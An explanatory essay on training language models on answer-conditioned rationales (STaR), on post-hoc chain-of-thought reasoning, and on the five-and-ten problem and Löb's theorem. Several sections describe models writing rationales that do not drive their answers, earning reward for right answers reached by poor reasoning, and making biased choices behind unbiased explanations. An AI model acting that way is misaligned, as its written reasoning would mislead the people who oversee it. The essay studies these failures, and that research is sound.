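# Self-training on answer-conditioned rationales: do justifications come to drive later choices?

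## The question and the four links of the training loop

Self-training on answer-conditioned rationales is a family of methods for teaching a language model to reason. The model receives a question and its correct answer, and writes an explanation that leads to that answer. The trainers then remove the answer from the prompt and train the model to write the same explanation without it. In a related group of methods, the model reasons without seeing the answer, and training strengthens whatever reasoning came before a correct result.

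Both approaches raise the question of whether training can turn a justification into a cause. An explanation written to fit a known answer played no part in producing that answer. After the model has trained on it, however, the same explanation might help produce the answer to a later question. Whether this happens depends on several steps in the training process, which are easier to judge one at a time.

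### How a model writes a rationale and then an answer

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. All of the model's output, including any reasoning, comes from repeating these steps.

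Hanada (2026) gives an example in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. Five apples cost 15 dollars. Someone buys six apples and two oranges, hands over 50 dollars and gets 20 back. How much does an orange cost? When asked for only the answer in early 2025, ChatGPT wrongly replied 5 dollars. When asked to explain as well, it wrote that an apple costs 3 dollars, six cost 18, the buyer paid 30 in all, and 12 were left for the two oranges. It then gave the right answer, 6 dollars. The model used no separate reasoning module to do this; the intermediate sums were already in the text when it reached the answer, and each one made the next step easy.

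The passage between the question and the final answer is the rationale, also called a chain of thought. Write x for the question, r for the rationale and y for the final answer. The probability of an answer is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r),

where the sum runs over every rationale the model could write. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, the paper that introduced the best-known method of this kind, describe the model in these terms: it first samples a rationale and then predicts an answer. The factor p(r | x) covers which rationales the model tends to write, and p(y | x, r) covers what it answers once a rationale is in place. The second factor still contains x. The model has the question in front of it when it answers, so it could in principle ignore the rationale altogether.

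"Choice" here means the final answer y in any form, such as a number, a multiple-choice option, or the software tool a model selects when it works as an agent.

### Fine-tuning, self-training and outcome rewards

A model's weights change only during training, so the reasoning it writes in ordinary use leaves them unchanged. For each token in a training text, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 4.6 for a token with probability 0.01. The procedure then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the total penalty.

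Fine-tuning means continuing this process on a model that has already been through its main training, usually with a much smaller and more specialised set of texts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, notes that matching a set of example responses makes the features of those examples more common in what the model writes afterwards. The trainers normally leave the question out of the penalty, since the model has to respond to questions and not write them. For an example made of a question, a rationale and an answer, the penalty is therefore

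−log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r).

Each token of the rationale counts in this expression just as each token of the answer does, and the rationale is usually much longer. The expression does not depend on how the rationale was produced. If a model wrote the rationale with the answer in its prompt, and the trainers then removed the answer, the example has the same form as one in which the reasoning actually led to the answer.

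In much fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write the examples, whereas self-training uses text that the same model generated. The appeal is mostly practical. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) points out that datasets with only questions and correct answers are easier to find than datasets that also contain good reasoning. The paper treats self-training for reasoning as an incomplete-data problem in which the model has to fill in the missing rationale.

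Some filter is necessary, because training on everything a model generates would, on average, not move the weights in any consistent direction. Lambert describes a common recipe called rejection sampling. The model generates 10 to 30 or more responses to each prompt, a scoring step ranks them, and fine-tuning uses only the best. When the questions have known answers, the score can simply be right or wrong. The known answers then serve as an answer key that does not depend on the model's beliefs or choices.

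An outcome reward is a crude training signal of this sort, since it scores the final answer but not the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with process-based supervision, which grades the reasoning itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a particularly pure case of outcome reward, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, giving its reasoning before its answer. A fixed rule compares the final answer with the correct one or, for programming problems, runs the code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight encourages the model to put its reasoning between the required tags, but neither reward depends on what the reasoning contains.

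The training procedure then compares each attempt with the other 15. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average score is 0.25, ignoring the reward for tags. Subtracting that average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the attempts with positive weights more probable and the others less so.

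The underlying mathematics is close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Hanada derives the basic rule, known as the policy gradient: generate responses, compute for each one the change in weights that would make it more probable, and multiply that change by the reward. In the present notation a response is a rationale plus an answer, and its log-probability splits into two parts:

log p(r, y | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r).

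The reward multiplies both, so a correct answer strengthens the rationale that came before it, whether or not the rationale contributed to that answer. Lambert writes that training raises the likelihood of behaviours "correlated with correct answers", and the reward requires only that correlation. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) criticises training regimes for rewarding accurate answers but not the dependence of those answers on the reasoning.

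### Deliberation and post-hoc justification

A buyer choosing between three used cars writes down the mileage, service history and price of each, compares them, and picks the blue one. This is deliberation, in which the reasoning produces the choice. If the blue car had twice the mileage, the buyer would pick a different one.

Now suppose that the buyer fell for the blue car on sight and wrote the list afterwards. This is post-hoc justification, where the choice produces the reasoning. If the car's mileage were doubled, the buyer would replace the line about mileage with something about the upholstery, but would still buy the blue car. The two lists could be identical word for word, so to tell them apart, one has to change an entry and see whether the purchase changes too. For a language model, the corresponding quantity is causal reliance, the degree to which changing the rationale changes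 the answer that follows it.

The order of the text doesn't show whether the rationale led to the answer. Language models easily mislead readers here because a rationale that appears before the answer looks like deliberation. The car buyer also wrote the list before signing the contract, but had already fallen for the blue car. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use the term post-hoc reasoning for cases in which the model's answer has formed before the rationale begins, and they call it a pre-committed answer. Liu and colleagues also include cases in which the answer forms early in the rationale and the remaining text works backwards from it.

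Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, turn the idea into a procedure. They cut a rationale off after each sentence, force the model to answer immediately, and record the sequence of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. Anything the model writes after the last change in that sequence may be explanation after the decision, but an answer that forms early may still be open to revision. Cox and colleagues treat early formation and openness to revision as separate questions, because a model that does not need its rationale to reach an answer may still follow a different rationale if given one.

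Showing the model the correct answer ensures that the answer precedes the rationale. The shown answer is called a hint, and a rationale written after seeing it is called an answer-conditioned rationale. Such a rationale can still be good reasoning. A student who works backward from the solution in the back of a textbook often finds a valid derivation, but sometimes finds a flawed one that happens to reach the right number.

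### The four links

If the buyer throws the list away, no later purchase depends on its reasons, however flimsy they were. Likewise, when a language model justifies an answer in a single run, its weights don't change, so the justification doesn't affect how it answers the next question. In that sense, the justification is harmless. It can still mislead a reader, which worries Liu and colleagues because they want people to be able to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning.

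Training could supply the missing dependence. Imagine that the buyer keeps the list in a notebook and consults it before buying the next car. "Only consider cars with one previous owner" went into the notebook because the blue car happened to have had one owner. Three years later it rules out a better car. For a model, the weights play the part of the notebook, and the path from a justification to a later choice has four links:

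1. The answer shapes the rationale.
2. The rationale changes the weights.
3. The changed weights produce new rationales on new questions.
4. Those new rationales determine new choices.

When the model is given the answer as a hint, the answer is meant to influence the rationale, but its influence can be weak. If the model would have written much the same text without the hint, the text is ordinary reasoning. With an outcome reward and no hint, the answer key acts through selection, because training favours rationales that reached the correct answer, even if none was written with knowledge of that answer. The model can also commit to an answer before writing the rationale, and then its own answer shapes the text.

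The step from rationale to weights is close to automatic, since the rationale's tokens enter the penalty directly. How much the weights change varies a great deal. A rationale that the model already finds highly probable incurs almost no penalty, so fine-tuning on it changes the weights little, while an unfamiliar one changes them more. A rationale that the filter discards has no effect through fine-tuning.

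Whether the rationale carries over to new questions is much less certain. A model might learn to reproduce the rationale for the question it trained on and write as before on everything else, as if the notebook entry applied only to that one blue car. The justification can affect later choices only if some part of it reappears on questions that don't involve the original answer. That part could be a general premise, such as the rule about previous owners, or merely a style of argument.

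The last step depends on the factor p(y | x, r). If it barely varies with r, the model is in effect answering from the question alone. Training may then have greatly changed the rationales without those changes affecting any of the model's choices.

Justifications drive later choices only if all four links hold, because the influence has to pass through each in turn. Training can also change later choices without the rationale's influence, because each example includes the answer and learning the answer changes the weights too. So if a model chooses differently after training on justified answers, that alone does not show that the justifications were responsible. A cleaner comparison would train two copies of a model on the same questions and answers but with different rationales, then test whether their later choices differ.

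In self-training, the path can also form a loop, because the new rationales and choices may become training text for the next round. People compare this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent reasoning about itself proves that taking a ten-dollar bill would be worse than taking a five, so it takes the five, which makes the claim it proved true. A justification learned in the weights might persist in a similar way, by steering the model away from choices that would show the justification is wrong.

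## How a proof makes itself true in the five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and all it cares about is how much money it gets. Obviously it should take the ten. Yet some reasonable-looking programs take the five, because they can prove, without any error of logic, that taking the ten yields nothing. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs cause trouble. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent works out what would follow logically from its own program producing each possible output.)

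In the five-and-ten problem, the argument produces the choice, and the choice then makes the argument true. This reverses the order of post-hoc justification, where the choice comes first.

### The agent and its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that face agents who are part of the world they reason about, describe the problem with two short programs. The world is a program U, which runs the agent and pays 10 if the agent outputs 10, or 5 if it outputs 5. The agent is a program A, which has the source code of both programs, including its own. It works as follows:

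1. For a long but limited time, A searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5 then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it outputs 5.
3. Otherwise it outputs 10.

This looks safe. The default is the right answer, and A departs from it only on finding a proof that the five pays more.

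The problem starts with how formal logic defines "if". The sentence "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. When p is false, the sentence is true whatever q is, and logicians call it vacuously true. So if A outputs 5, the sentence "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0" is true, and so is "if A outputs 10 then U outputs a million". Neither sentence is the counterfactual we wanted, which is a claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

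An agent that has proved it will take the five can therefore prove anything about what would happen if it took the ten. The reason it would prove that it will take the five is less obvious, and explaining it requires Löb's theorem (1955).

### Löb's theorem

Take a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which is strong enough to express facts about its own proofs. Write ⊢ P for "the system proves P", and □P for the sentence, inside the system, that a proof of P exists. Löb's theorem is then:

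if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

If the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. The system can also prove this fact about itself, which gives the form Demski and Garrabrant use: □(□P → P) → □P.

Martin Löb proved the theorem to answer a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Such a sentence is provable. More generally, the system proves □P → P only when it can prove P. An article in *Inference* explains that this is surprising because, if the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so □P → P holds for every P.

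The proof is short. It needs three properties of provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists as the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions:

- If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A.
- ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- ⊢ □A → □□A.

It also needs a self-referential sentence S, built so that the system proves S equivalent to □S → P. From there:

1. Since S implies □S → P, the first two conditions give □S → (□□S → □P).
2. The third condition gives □S → □□S, so □S → □P.
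3. By assumption □P → P, so □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so the system has just proved S, and it therefore also proves □S.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give P.

The argument uses no independent evidence for P. The assumption that a proof of P would make P true is enough.

### From the theorem to the five dollars

Let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0". Suppose P has a proof.

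1. Given enough time, A finds the proof. It has x = 5 and y = 0, so A outputs 5.
2. U then pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. A does not output 10, which makes the second half vacuously true.
4. So P is true.

All of this follows from the source code of A and U, so the formal system can prove □P → P by the same reasoning. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P without assuming that P is provable. A finds that proof and takes the five dollars.

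Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no false step, and P really is true of this agent, precisely because the agent takes the five. More thinking doesn't help either, since a longer search only makes it more certain that A reaches the proof. (A's search has a time limit, but versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of limited length, and they apply when the limit is large enough.)

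*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* simplifies the argument further. An agent chooses between drinking coffee, worth 1, and dying, worth −100, and follows the rule "if I can prove that I will die, I die; otherwise I drink coffee". A proof that the agent dies would make it die, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Although nobody would write that rule on purpose, A's rule implicitly contains it, because any proof that A takes the five can be extended, through a vacuous truth, into a proof that the five pays more.

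The same mechanism can also produce a good result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. But a proof of cooperation would cause cooperation, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and both copies cooperate. Whether the theorem leads to a good or bad outcome depends on what the program's rule does when it finds a proof.

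### Why the order of the search matters

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the derivation's first step, pointing out that a proof can exist without being the first one the agent finds. An agent that stops at the first proof ranking its options might find an honest one first and take the ten. In that case, the existence of a proof of P would not make the agent take the five, so the derivation would fail.

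A as written ignores proofs that favour the ten and keeps searching, so the objection does not work against it. But the objection does show that A is lopsided, as Demski and Garrabrant admit. They also consider a fairer agent, which accepts a proof in favour of either bill and tries short proofs first. This agent takes the ten, because U's code makes it very easy to prove that the ten pays 10.

That escape is fragile. Slepnev imagines adding a long, pointless computation to the part of the world program that pays out the larger sum. This lengthens a non-spurious proof, which has to work through the computation, but a spurious proof stays about the same length because it can skip the computation by showing that this part of the program never runs. In a complicated world, the shortest proof may well be the spurious one. Checking proofs for validity doesn't rule out the spurious ones, because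 they are valid.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when the failure occurs for one simple class of agents. These agents know the order in which they check possible payoffs for each action, and they store the first payoff they can prove. Suppose ties go to the ten. If the agent checks "pays 5" first for the five and "pays 0" first for the ten, it takes the five. If it checks "pays 0" first for both, it takes the ten, but for a bad reason, because it has proved that it won't take the five and so has recorded the five as paying 0. The two cases differ only in the search order and the agent's knowledge of that order. Benson-Tilsen identifies this knowledge as the dangerous kind of self-knowledge.

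### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known remedy is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", which makes the agent do whatever it has proved it will not do. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives a version based on an idea by Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks each action for a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action at once.

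To see why the rule works, suppose the formal system proved that A will not take the ten. The rule would then make A take the ten, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system never does that, so there is no such proof and the rule never fires. A spurious proof that taking the ten pays 0, combined with the proof that it pays 10, would prove that A won't take the ten, so the spurious proof can't exist.

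Slepnev's version needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023), a proposed solution to spurious counterfactuals, describes a version that real computers could in principle run. The agent searches proofs in order of length, applying the chicken rule to each. If the shortest proof of an action's payoff has length n, then no proof of length n or less shows that the agent will avoid that action. By searching a little further, the agent can extend this guarantee to proofs somewhat longer than n.

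Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unattractive because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. But Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the simple agents just described, a search order guarantees the best result only if it is equivalent to the chicken rule. One equivalent is to look for proofs of the best payoffs first. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows that an agent doing this gets the best outcome it can prove attainable, but can go wrong when it assesses other programs. Take a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Medium and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. Since the program never outputs Medium, the statement "if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3"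 is vacuously true, and the method may pick Medium as the best action.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that a spurious proof can avoid mentioning the action. Suppose the agent pictures a number when, and only when, it is about to choose that number. From a brain scan, one might prove that the agent will picture a 5 without first proving that it will take the five. Taking the ten would then imply picturing both numbers, a contradiction from which anything follows. The objection fails for an agent with Slepnev's oracle, because the contradiction proves that the agent won't take the ten, and the rule covers every such proof. It has more force against an agent with an incomplete proof search. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant describes a searcher that never proves "I take 5" but does prove "I take 5 and 1+1=2", and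 completes the loop that way.

### Forced exploration

An agent that reasons with probabilities has a related problem. To evaluate the ten, it calculates how much money to expect given that it takes the ten. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, the calculation divides zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem often remains even if an agent is slightly uncertain of its own actions, as one might expect any real agent to be. For example, an agent might nearly always take the left path and believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do foolish things. The uncertainty makes this expectation well defined, but it is still a very poor guide to what lies down the right-hand path.

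A stronger remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent try each action occasionally, with some small probability ε. Over many similar decisions, this supplies real evidence about every option. The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

Exploration can be dangerous because some actions are disastrous or irreversible. Garrabrant's example is an agent that explores by shutting itself off. Exploration can also mislead an agent about which policies are good. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard, and an interviewer who can read the candidate's source code. An unpredictable one-off theft might be profitable and go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject a candidate with a habit of stealing. The candidate would then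 wrongly learn from exploring that stealing is a good policy.

### Replacing the logical "if"

Exploration and the chicken rule both leave the agent's method of comparing options in place. A more direct approach is to stop using logical implication to work out an action's consequences. Causal decision theory, as formalised with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, represents the agent's action as a single point in a diagram of causes and effects. To evaluate taking the ten, one cuts the links leading into that point, sets it to "take the ten", and follows the consequences forward. Cutting those links keeps the agent's knowledge that it will take the five from affecting the calculation, which gives the ten a value of 10.

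This handles the five-and-ten problem easily, but Soares and Fallenstein see two problems with it. Someone has to decide which part of the world counts as the action, which is hard if the agent is made of millions of transistors or runs on several machines. The method also gives poor results when other parts of the world depend on the agent's program. For example, two identical programs might play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so an agent that reasons causally defects whatever p is. But the two programs always make the same choice, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 2.

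Another option is to weaken the agent's logic. Löb's theorem depends on the three provability conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy analogous conditions and become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself. The paper offers two replacement logics that block the theorem. An agent using them would presumably also lose the theorem's benefits, such as FairBot's cooperation with its copy.

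### An agent that never tries the ten

Few real systems choose by searching for proofs, but a reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that the core of the problem does not depend on any particular algorithm. Any agent that compares its options has to form some view of what would happen if it took an action it won't in fact take, and that view can be wrong in many ways. The reply adds that a breakdown is not inevitable.

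The clearest evidence on this side comes from learning. A simple agent might estimate what each bill pays, always take the bill with the higher estimate, and update the estimate only for the bill it took. If it starts with estimates of 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, it takes the five, receives 5, and confirms its estimate. However many times it repeats this, its estimate for the ten never changes. If it instead took the lower-rated bill on one round in a hundred, chosen at random, it would discover its mistake after about a hundred rounds on average. After that, exploration would cost it about 5 cents a round.

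*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that a far more sophisticated learner can fail in the same way. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on what will turn out to be true, and successful traders gain influence. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the ten will pay badly, with the bet void if the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent consults the market and takes the five. This voids the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can place the same bet in the next round.

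Commenters on Garrabrant's post question how fundamental this difficulty is. One observes that suitably designed agents with a halting oracle can solve the problem without a chicken rule, and suggests that the fault lies in the approximation rather than in the ideal it approximates. Another notes that the inductor handles this example correctly if it gives probability 1 to everything already proved, since the payoffs here are easy to prove. That fix works only when the payoffs can be proved, and an agent usually learns from experience because they can't be proved.

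Theoretical work on learning agents suggests the same thing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn to predict their own actions along with everything else. It proves that, under certain conditions, these agents settle into behaviour that is approximately the best response to their subjective beliefs. The guarantee does not extend to objectively optimal behaviour, which the paper defines separately.

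So Löb's theorem seems to play a role only for agents that reason by proof, while the missing feedback is a much more general problem. The proof-based agent's choice also makes its claim about the ten vacuously true, whereas the learned agent's belief about the ten is false and the agent never finds out. Demski and Garrabrant call the wider problem a spurious counterfactual, meaning a mistaken view of an untaken action that survives because it keeps the agent from taking that action.

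People also hold odd beliefs about actions they don't take, usually without harm. Demski remarks that someone who is sure to take the ten might imagine that they would have to be blind to take the five. The belief is absurd, but the person still gets ten dollars, because an absurd belief does harm only when it is about the better option.

### Four conditions for self-confirming reasoning

For reasoning to confirm itself as it does in the five-and-ten problem, four things have to be true:

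1. **The reasoning concerns the agent's own options.** An agent's conclusions about tomorrow's weather don't change the weather, but its conclusions about the ten can change whether it takes the ten.
2. **The reasoning causes the choice.** Without the spurious proof, A would have taken the ten by default. The chicken rule works by reversing this connection, so that a proof that the agent will avoid an action makes the agent take it.
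3. **The choice shields the reasoning from refutation.** Once the agent has taken the five, it gets no evidence about the ten. Forced exploration removes the shield.
4. **Nothing outside corrects the reasoning.** If a bystander showed the simple learner what the ten pays, its estimate would change even if it had never taken the ten.

A post-hoc justification fails the second condition because the choice came before it. It could meet that condition only if training on the justification later shaped a new choice.

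## How STaR turns a justification into a premise

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is a training method that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. It starts with questions and their correct answers, but only a few written-out solutions, and the model writes the rest of the reasoning. When the model gets a question wrong, it writes its reasoning again with the correct answer as a hint.

### The algorithm

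The method needs a pretrained model, a set of questions with an answer key, and about ten worked examples. The worked examples go into the prompt to show the model what a rationale looks like. Each round of training then has six steps:

1. The model attempts every question, writing a rationale and then an answer.
2. A program checks the answers against the key and keeps every rationale that ended in the correct one.
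3. For each question the model got wrong, the program marks the correct answer in the prompt, and the model writes a new rationale and answer.
4. The program keeps the new rationale if it ends in the marked answer.
5. The program deletes the mark, which leaves a question, a rationale and an answer.
6. The program fine-tunes the original model on the rationales from steps 2 and 4 together.

The fine-tuned model attempts the questions in the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops improving. Fine-tuning restarts from the original weights each round to avoid overfitting. One round therefore influences the next only through the rationales its fine-tuned model writes.

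One of the paper's examples is the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market, and the hint is just the word "CORRECT" beside "grocery cart". The rationale first restates the question as a requirement that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checking out. It then gives the cart as the most sensible choice for holding groceries. This example is in the prompt to show the model how to respond to a hint, and the model writes its own rationales in the same style.

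### Removing the hint

Zelikman and colleagues call steps 3 to 5 "rationalization". The deletion in step 5 matters most here because it puts the rationale before the answer in the training example, even though the model wrote the rationale to fit an answer it had already seen. Fine-tuning on that example trains the model to write this rationale when it sees only the question, and to give this answer after writing the rationale.

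What the model learns from this depends on the rationale. The paper includes a random sample of hinted rationales for questions the model first got wrong. One question was how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, with "bark" marked as correct. The model wrote that dogs bark to communicate with each other. This general statement is true and would be a good premise for other questions about dogs.

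Another question asks where the courthouse of an American town is likely to be. With "center of town" marked as the correct answer, the model wrote that "the capital city is the location of the capital of a state" and concluded that the courthouse is in the center of town. The filter would keep this rationale too, since it ends in the right answer. Training on it teaches the model to bring up capital cities and then jump to an unrelated conclusion. The model can probably fit such examples most easily by learning the answer from the question and ignoring the rationale, which would make its later answers depend less on its rationales.

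Many of the sampled rationales follow a template: the answer must have some property, the marked option has it, so that option is the answer. Zelikman and colleagues admit that this looks more like template-matching than reasoning, but they judge the hinted rationales about as good as those the model wrote without hints.

Leaving the hints in place also causes a problem. In some experiments, the training data included examples with the hint still visible, so that the model would stay able to use hints. The model learned that the final answer always matched the hint. On a question about where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that "the airport is a place where people can wait for flights", but then answered "train station", the hinted option.

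Hints may also strengthen biases. If a stereotype helps predict the answers in a dataset, STaR will reinforce it, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that hints can draw out biased answers the model would not have reached unaided. They find it encouraging that the model leaves gender out of its explanations when gender is irrelevant. In one of their examples, the model is asked where a woman should store her sunglasses and answers "purse" because people keep sunglasses in purses. But that answer would be less natural for a man, so her gender may have influenced the choice without appearing in the rationale. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a model could choose in a biased way and still write unbiased rationales.

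### What the hints contributed

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and the scores are low by today's standards. CommonsenseQA has five-option questions about everyday life, like the one about grapes, and GSM8K has grade-school maths word problems.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
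| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Share of training questions covered by hinted rationales | 8.5% | 0.5% |

On both datasets, most of the improvement over answer-only training came from rationales that the model wrote without a hint. Hints supplied rationales for roughly 830 CommonsenseQA questions and fewer than 40 GSM8K questions. On GSM8K, the version with hints scored 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference of about eight test questions, and it also trained for ten more rounds, so this result is very weak evidence that hints help.

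The 3.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA is larger but hard to interpret, because the model may have learned from the answers in the hinted examples rather than from the rationales. The size of the gain also depended on whether the fine-tuning data included the worked examples. Without them, hints raised accuracy by 9 points, from 60.9% to 69.9%.

Hints made the clearest difference in arithmetic. The model added two numbers by writing out the digits and carries column by column, in a format called a scratchpad. At first it solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums, so nearly all the two-digit examples in the first round must have come from hints. After one round of training, it solved 32% of two-digit sums without any hint. The version trained without hints learned in stages, usually doing badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered those one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, STaR solved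 89.5% of sums overall, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone.

So a model can learn a usable method from text it wrote with the answer in view. But addition is an especially favourable case, because a sum has essentially one correct scratchpad in this format. A correct scratchpad written from the answer is therefore the same text that the model would produce by calculating correctly without seeing the answer. A question about courthouses has many possible rationales, and knowing the right answer does little to identify the good ones.

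### The case for reasoning backwards

Without hints, STaR eventually stops improving. The model trains only on questions it already answers correctly, so it gets no training signal from the ones it fails. The rationales it writes unaided also tend to come from questions where it is already confident, and training on them changes the weights less.

Knowing the answer makes a rationale easier to find. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the model can work backward from the answer to a solution, or use the answer to judge whether each step leads toward it. They compare this to real problems where people know the result but struggle to justify it. They also describe the process probabilistically, as a search among rationales that fit the answer.

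An alternative is to let the model try each question many times, choosing tokens more randomly. Zelikman and colleagues found that this produced worse models, because random attempts often reached the right answer through bad reasoning. In arithmetic, the scratchpads gradually became meaningless. Ten attempts also take about ten times as long as one.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) came to the opposite conclusion. They trained Google's PaLM 2 models on competition maths and programming problems. In preliminary experiments, hints substantially increased the number of solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning, so they left hints out and relied on repeated sampling. They give no figures for the comparison. The strength of the models may explain the disagreement. GPT-J could solve so few problems that many of its extra successes from repeated sampling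 were probably lucky, whereas a stronger model given enough attempts will often find a real solution.

### Right answers with poor reasons

STaR is based on the assumption that a rationale ending in the right answer is better than one ending in the wrong answer. This works well for addition, where a mistake in the scratchpad nearly always makes the total wrong. But on CommonsenseQA, random guessing is right 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question raise that to about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues concede that tasks with a high chance of guessing correctly, such as yes-or-no decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they leave filtering them as an open problem.

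Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, it guesses correctly on another 12%, so 12 of every 52 rationales that pass the filter, or 23%, come from guessing. With two options, it guesses correctly on another 30%, and the share rises to 30 of every 70, or 43%. Hints weaken the filter further because the model can copy the marked answer regardless of the reasoning it has written.

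*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested how much these poor rationales matter. It used PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists rules, some about invented creatures ("Every wumpus is feisty"), and asks whether a statement is true or false. The model LLaMA 13B attempted 200 puzzles and went through two rounds of STaR without hints. In some versions it used LogicGuide, a tool that has the model restate the rules in formal logic and then allows only valid deductions from them.

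Without the tool, training on every rationale with a right answer gave no meaningful improvement. With the tool, training on rationales filtered the same way raised accuracy on new puzzles from 72% to 80% after one round. In some of these rationales, the model still made a few valid deductions and then guessed the answer. Training only on rationales whose logic the tool had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%. This stricter filter can only remove examples from a given batch, so the improvement probably came from better reasoning rather than more data.

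The benefit also carried over to other problems. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions to logic puzzles and tested it, without the tool, on questions from standardised exams. It scored 65% after training on solutions written with the tool, 58.3% after training on solutions written without it, and 52.5% with no such training. Both sets of solutions had correct answers, so the reasoning itself seems to account for the difference. But the solutions written without the tool also improved the score, so filtering for right answers can still help when guessing is easy.

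Later researchers encountered the same problem. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model trained with outcome rewards, found that multiple-choice answers were often easy to guess, so illogical reasoning could earn full reward. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) proposes having a language model compare rationales in pairs and training a checker on the results. The checker was better at identifying solutions with valid reasoning, but repeated comparisons could amplify the language model's preference for longer rationales.

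### Answer-conditioned rationales in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use STaR as a baseline, with or without its hints. *EpiCaR* (2026) includes the hints and notes that STaR often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) compare their method with a simpler version of STaR that trains only on the model's unaided correct attempts.

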